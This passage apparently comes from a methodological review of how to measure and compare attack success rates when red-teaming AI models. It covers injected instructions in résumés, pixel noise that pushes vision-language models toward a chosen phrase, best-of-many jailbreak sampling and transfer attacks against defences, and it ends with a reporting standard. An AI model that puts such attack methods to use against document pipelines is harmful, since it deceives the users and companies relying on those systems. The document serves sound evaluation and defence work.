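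They also inserted the injections after extraction, so the experiment doesn't show how many would get through a real parser. All ten were instructions or appeals to the model, so the results don't show whether the warnings would help against hidden keywords, which are far more common in real résumés.

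## What a cross-model evaluation should report

Attack success rates (ASRs) from different studies often can't be compared, as with GPT-4.1's results on peer review and résumé screening. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the probabilities describe the same kind of event and each study estimates its own accurately.

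Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and an older one on 31%. But the new method used the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one used a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. A test that gives an altered invoice ten chances to cause an error should therefore give the unaltered invoice ten chances too.

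### Recording the whole system

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the choice of test cases. With documents, it also depends on the pipeline.

Testers should first save the test file in the form a sender would use and publish its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if any byte changes, so that laboratories can check whether they tested the same file. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* that several studies tested images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. A pixel raised from 200 to 200.4 returns to 200 when the attacker saves the file, so such a study may measure an attack that nobody could send.

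Testers should also report the parser and renderer versions, the input route, the tokeniser, and the size of the page image when it reaches the model. Services shrink images, so the size at upload is not enough. Testers should give the exact model version and the access point, because one model can be vulnerable to different attacks through different services. They should include the test date, because a hosted service can change without changing its name, and the page count, because some services switch to text for long files. They should also give the full prompt, the number of repeats, and settings such as how long the model reasons. If they can't find out one of these details, they should say so.

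### Crossing models with pipelines

Testing every model on the same saved outputs from each pipeline separates the effect of the model from the effect of the pipeline. With two models and two pipelines, such as one that extracts text and one that produces page images, this crossed design has four combinations.

Each page needs four versions:

- The plain version is the original page, which shows how often the model errs anyway.
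- The random version has the same amount of change with no aim, like the random noise in the tests of the WASP watermark.
- The benign version uses the same technique honestly, for example replacement text that repeats the visible words, and shows whether a defence reacts to the technique or to the deception.
- The attacked version contains the actual attack.

It also helps to run each attack on a system already known to be vulnerable. Kaur explains why with a hypothetical attack that succeeds on 90% of tries against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one. A single failure is then nine times as likely if the system is safe. If the attack succeeded equally often on both, its failure would be no evidence of safety.

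With 200 pages, this design takes 3,200 calls to run once. Testers who can afford more calls should usually add pages before repeats, because attacks through parsers tend to work every time or never. A few repeats on a subset will show whether that holds.

Some combinations are impossible, such as giving an image to a text-only model, and the report should leave those cells blank instead of entering zero. Testers should also run each product as customers receive it. If an agent chooses its own route, they should test it both with the route fixed, to see how the model handles each input, and with a free choice, to see how often it checks the page.

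### What an average can hide

Suppose a company tests a filter against hidden text on two models. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model and route | ASR before the filter | ASR after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, text | 80% | 5% |
| Model A, page image | 10% | 10% |
| Model B, text | 70% | 60% |
| Model B, page image | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 42.5% | 21.25% |
| Worst case | 80% | 60% |

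A vendor that tested only model A on text could truthfully advertise a 94% reduction. Across all four combinations, the average falls by half and the worst case by only a quarter. An attacker who learns or guesses which system a company uses will target the worst case.

The average is also misleading because it gives each combination equal weight. A company that sends all its files to model B as text would see its ASR fall from 70% to 60%, a relative reduction of 14%. With the full table, readers can find the row that applies to them.

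The table doesn't show why the filter fails on model B. If each model receives text from its own vendor's extractor, the hidden text might get past the filter in 6% of files in A's pipeline and 86% in B's. Those rates would account for the whole difference without any change in either model's behaviour. But if both models received identical filtered text, the difference would have to come from the models, and a better extractor would not help.

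### Measuring delivery

On a system they control, testers can save the exact input the model receives. For pixel noise, they should report how much remains after resizing, or how far it moves the vision encoder's output. They can then measure the model's behaviour by giving it the saved input directly, as Li did with text extracted from Office files.

Evaluators can conclude less about a service that hides its pipeline. If a reply contains a planted string that nothing on the visible page could suggest, the string must have reached the model. Its absence is inconclusive, because the model may have received the string and ignored it.

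The delivery rate and the success rate after delivery must each be at least as high as the ASR, so an ASR of 40% means that both are at least 40%. A low ASR constrains these rates much less. At 2%, the service could be blocking nearly every attack before it reaches a model with no defences, or passing every attack to a model that is almost never fooled.

Evaluators can narrow the possibilities by submitting harmless marker files, like those used to identify parsers, or by asking the model to transcribe the page, although VLMs sometimes correct what they read. If the same model gives different results through two access points, the pipeline is a likely cause, but the two providers may also configure the model differently. Without evidence that the attack reached the model, a low ASR describes a service on a particular date and doesn't show that its model is robust.

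### A changed answer and a chosen answer

An attack can spoil an answer without producing the one the attacker wants. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, measured both outcomes on the same replies. To seven pictures, including a shipping bill and a screenshot of code, they added faint noise meant to make vision-language models produce a chosen phrase, such as a web address or a request for a card number. They compared four small open models' replies to the clean and altered pictures, 6,615 pairs in all.

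| Model | Wording of reply changed | Meaning clearly changed | Any trace of the chosen phrase | The phrase itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% | 0.95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% | 0% |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% | 0.03% |

Two studies could report ASRs of 66.4% and 0.03% from these same replies. The higher figure matters to a company that needs a contract read correctly, and the lower one to a company worried about a forged account number. Liu and Lao describe the gap between disruption and any trace of the phrase as about 90-fold, with disruption measured by changes in wording. When it is measured by changes in meaning, the gap is about 62-fold.

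The pooled 66.4% doesn't describe any of the four models. Three changed their wording almost every time and BLIP-2 never did, so the figure mostly reflects BLIP-2's one-third share of the pairs. BLIP-2's software halves the width and height of each picture, which may remove the noise, and the model then compresses the picture heavily. Liu and Lao suggest both as explanations for its resistance, among others, but didn't test them. Shrinking the pictures in the same way for one of the Qwen models would show how much the resizing matters. Liu and Lao also report no control with random noise, so some of the disruption may not come from the attack's design.

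Systems can rank differently depending on whether an evaluation counts how often the correct label disappears or how often a particular wrong label appears. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-recognition services, which return several labels for each picture. On average, the correct label disappeared for 19.3% of altered pictures on Baidu's service and 6.4% on Alibaba's. The wrong label that the attack had produced on the source model appeared for only 2.9% on Baidu's but 9.7% on Alibaba's. The wrong label can appear more often than the correct one disappears because a service may return both. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services by these results.

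A reply about an invoice can give both the correct total and the attacker's. Testers should therefore sort replies into categories that don't overlap: only the correct answer, only the attacker's answer, another wrong answer, both answers with a warning, both answers without a warning, and no answer. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

Errors by the judge that classifies replies can make two systems with the same ASR look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true ASR of 50% and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. If the judge recognises 90% of real successes on one system but also counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured ASR will be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. If it recognises 76% of successes on the other system and counts 16% of failures as successes, the measured ASR will be 46%. Humans should therefore check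 a sample of replies from every target. Liu and Lao's "human labeller" was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Which questions to count

Calculating each model's attack success rate (ASR) over the questions it answers correctly without the attack can make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose that, without the attack, model A answers 60 easy questions and 30 hard ones correctly, and model B answers only the 60 easy ones correctly. The attack spoils 6 of A's easy answers and 21 of its hard ones, and 12 of B's easy answers. A's ASR is then 30% and B's is 20%, but on the 60 easy questions A's is 10% and B's is 20%.

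| Questions counted | ASR on model A | ASR on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own clean-correct set | 27/90 = 30% | 12/60 = 20% |
| Questions both models answer correctly | 6/60 = 10% | 12/60 = 20% |

A looks weaker in the first row only because B had already failed the hard questions. The first row gives the share of correct answers at risk for a user of each model, while the second compares the models on the same questions. However, each added model shrinks this common set and leaves easier questions. Reports should give both rates and the size of each set.

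*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a common set of 5,000 photographs that four undefended image classifiers all labelled correctly. The defended classifiers did not label them all correctly. One of these, FD, was right on 81.4% of the clean photographs, and a standard attack on it had a "success rate" of 18.6%. That is the same as its error rate with no attack, so the attack may have had no effect.

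If testers recalculate the clean-correct set after adding a defence that makes the model fail on hard pages, those pages drop out of the denominator and the ASR may fall. Testers should fix the set before adding the defence and report accuracy on clean files with and without it.

### How much a small test can show

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates and works for small samples. For a measured rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, its 95% limits are

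$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

If every trial succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. For ten successes in ten trials, this is 10/13.84, so the true rate could be as low as 72%. Likewise, if all ten trials fail, the ASR could be as high as 28%.

Kaur calculates that a company needs 299 independent attempts without a success to rule out an ASR of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If the true ASR were 1%, that many attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes about ten times as many attempts.

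These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated questions about one page are not independent. Treating all 6,615 of Liu and Lao's pairs as independent would put the rate for any trace of the phrase between 0.6% and 1.0%. But the pairs come from only seven pictures, and the rate varied by picture from zero to 1.4%. The range for other pictures could be much wider.

Resampling by page deals with this problem. A program randomly draws as many pages as the test contains, allowing repeats, and keeps every reply about each page it draws. It recalculates the result from those replies, repeats the whole process thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Seven pictures are still too few for this method to work well.

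To compare two systems, the program should use the same drawn pages for both and calculate the difference in success rate for each draw. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 pages with system A and on 20 of the same 100 with system B. The interval for the difference depends on how many pages are in both groups, which these totals don't show. If B's 20 pages are all among A's 30, the interval runs from about 5 to 16 percentage points. If the two groups don't overlap, it runs from about −4 to 24, and the test hasn't shown which system is safer.

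### Sources, defences and unfamiliar attacks

A transfer study should publish a matrix with a row for each source, a column for each target, and direct attacks on the diagonal. Each source and target should be a model together with its pipeline. Results from Wang and colleagues show why the diagonal needs to stay separate. They built two simple attacks, one single-step and one ten-step, on the image classifier ResNet-50 and tried them on 12 other systems.

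| Target | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Average, including the source | 30.3% | 27.7% |
| Average, excluding the source | 28.7% | 21.7% |

The ten-step attack is twice as effective against the source model but transfers less well to other models. Wang and colleagues include the source model in their averages, which shrinks the gap between the attacks from 7 points to under 3.

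A document study should also include targets with different encoders and different ways of resizing or dividing a page. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attack methods on 18 models of four types. Earlier studies had mostly tested transfer between convolutional networks, which resemble one another. On the more varied targets, transfer was often weaker than those studies had suggested, and the ranking of the methods changed.

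*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing a defended system with transfer attacks built on the most similar model available, such as the same system without the defence, and on several models at once. These attacks help detect gradient masking, but *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a defended model can withstand them merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the model they were built on. The image purifier PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% under stronger attacks. A report on a defence should therefore also include an adaptive attack and state the attacker's knowledge, number of queries and computing time.

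Testers should also reserve whole families of attack that the defence's designers didn't use. Zhao and colleagues compared two other purifiers, NRP and DiffPure. A standard attack succeeded 78.9% of the time against NRP and 13.1% against DiffPure. An attack called CDA, which trains a network to generate the noise, succeeded 3.9% of the time against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure. In a study that used only one of these attacks, the choice of attack would determine which purifier looked far better.

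Testers should report false alarms separately for ordinary files and for harmless files matched to the attacks, because a detector can raise few false alarms on the first kind and many on the second.

### Where published guidance disagrees

Researchers who study transfer between image classifiers agree that many comparisons are unfair but disagree about how to make them fair. Wang and colleagues set the number of steps at ten for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) object in *SoK* that real attackers care about time and results, not steps. They advise running each attack until its success rate levels off and giving competing attacks equal time. In their tests, one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran longer.

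Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks transfer worse when run for more than about ten steps, and they recommend plotting success against the number of steps. The plot is informative, but an attacker who can't see the target's replies doesn't know where it peaks, so choosing the best point afterwards would overstate the danger. A fair test of risk would set a time limit and choose the stopping point in advance or on a different target.

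They also disagree about which attacks to compare. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues prefer to compare attacks of the same type with equal settings. Zhao and colleagues show that settings can reverse a ranking, using two methods that average over randomly altered copies of an image. The newer method beat the older one by 68.6% to 65.4% when the newer used 20 copies and the older used one. When both used 20 copies, the older method won with 76.5%.

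Suya and colleagues compare any attacks available to the same attacker, not just similar methods. When they gave an older query-based attack the four source models that a newer attack already used, the average number of queries it needed fell from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for the newer attack. Comparing similar methods shows which technical idea works better, but a company that wants to know its risk should compare all the attacks available to a fraudster, because a fraudster will use whatever works.

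All this guidance concerns image classifiers, so it understates how complicated it is to get a document to a model. It barely covers parsers, page counts or services that change how the input reaches the model. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* tests more than 30 methods and warns against using too few source and target models, but in a document study, ten models that use the same parser could all share the same weakness.

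### A compact reporting standard

| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The saved file, its hash and its page count | Testing a file nobody could send, or missing a switch of route in long files |
| Parser, renderer and tokeniser versions | Treating a software update as a change in the model |
| Input route and image size at the model | Calling a model robust when resizing removed the attack |
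| Model version, access point, settings and date | Applying a result to a different or later service |
| Prompt, repeats and the rule for combining them | Comparing one try with the best of many |
| Every tested combination of model and pipeline, and the worst case | Hiding a failure in an average |
| Plain, random and benign versions of each page | Blaming the attack for ordinary mistakes or fragility |
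| Delivery, or a statement that it is unknown | Confusing a blocked attack with a resistant model |
| Separate rates for any wrong answer and the attacker's answer | Presenting disruption as control |
| The judge's accuracy on each target | Mistaking scoring errors for differences in safety |
| ASR on each target's own set and on the common set | Rewarding a model that already fails on hard pages |
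| Intervals resampled by page, paired when comparing systems | Counting repeats as independent evidence |
| A source-to-target matrix with direct attacks kept separate | Mistaking a poor match for resistance |
| Adaptive attacks and unfamiliar attack families, with the attacker's budget | Crediting a defence for stopping only the attacks its designers expected |
| Accuracy on clean files, and false alarms on ordinary and matched files | Overlooking what the defence costs honest users |
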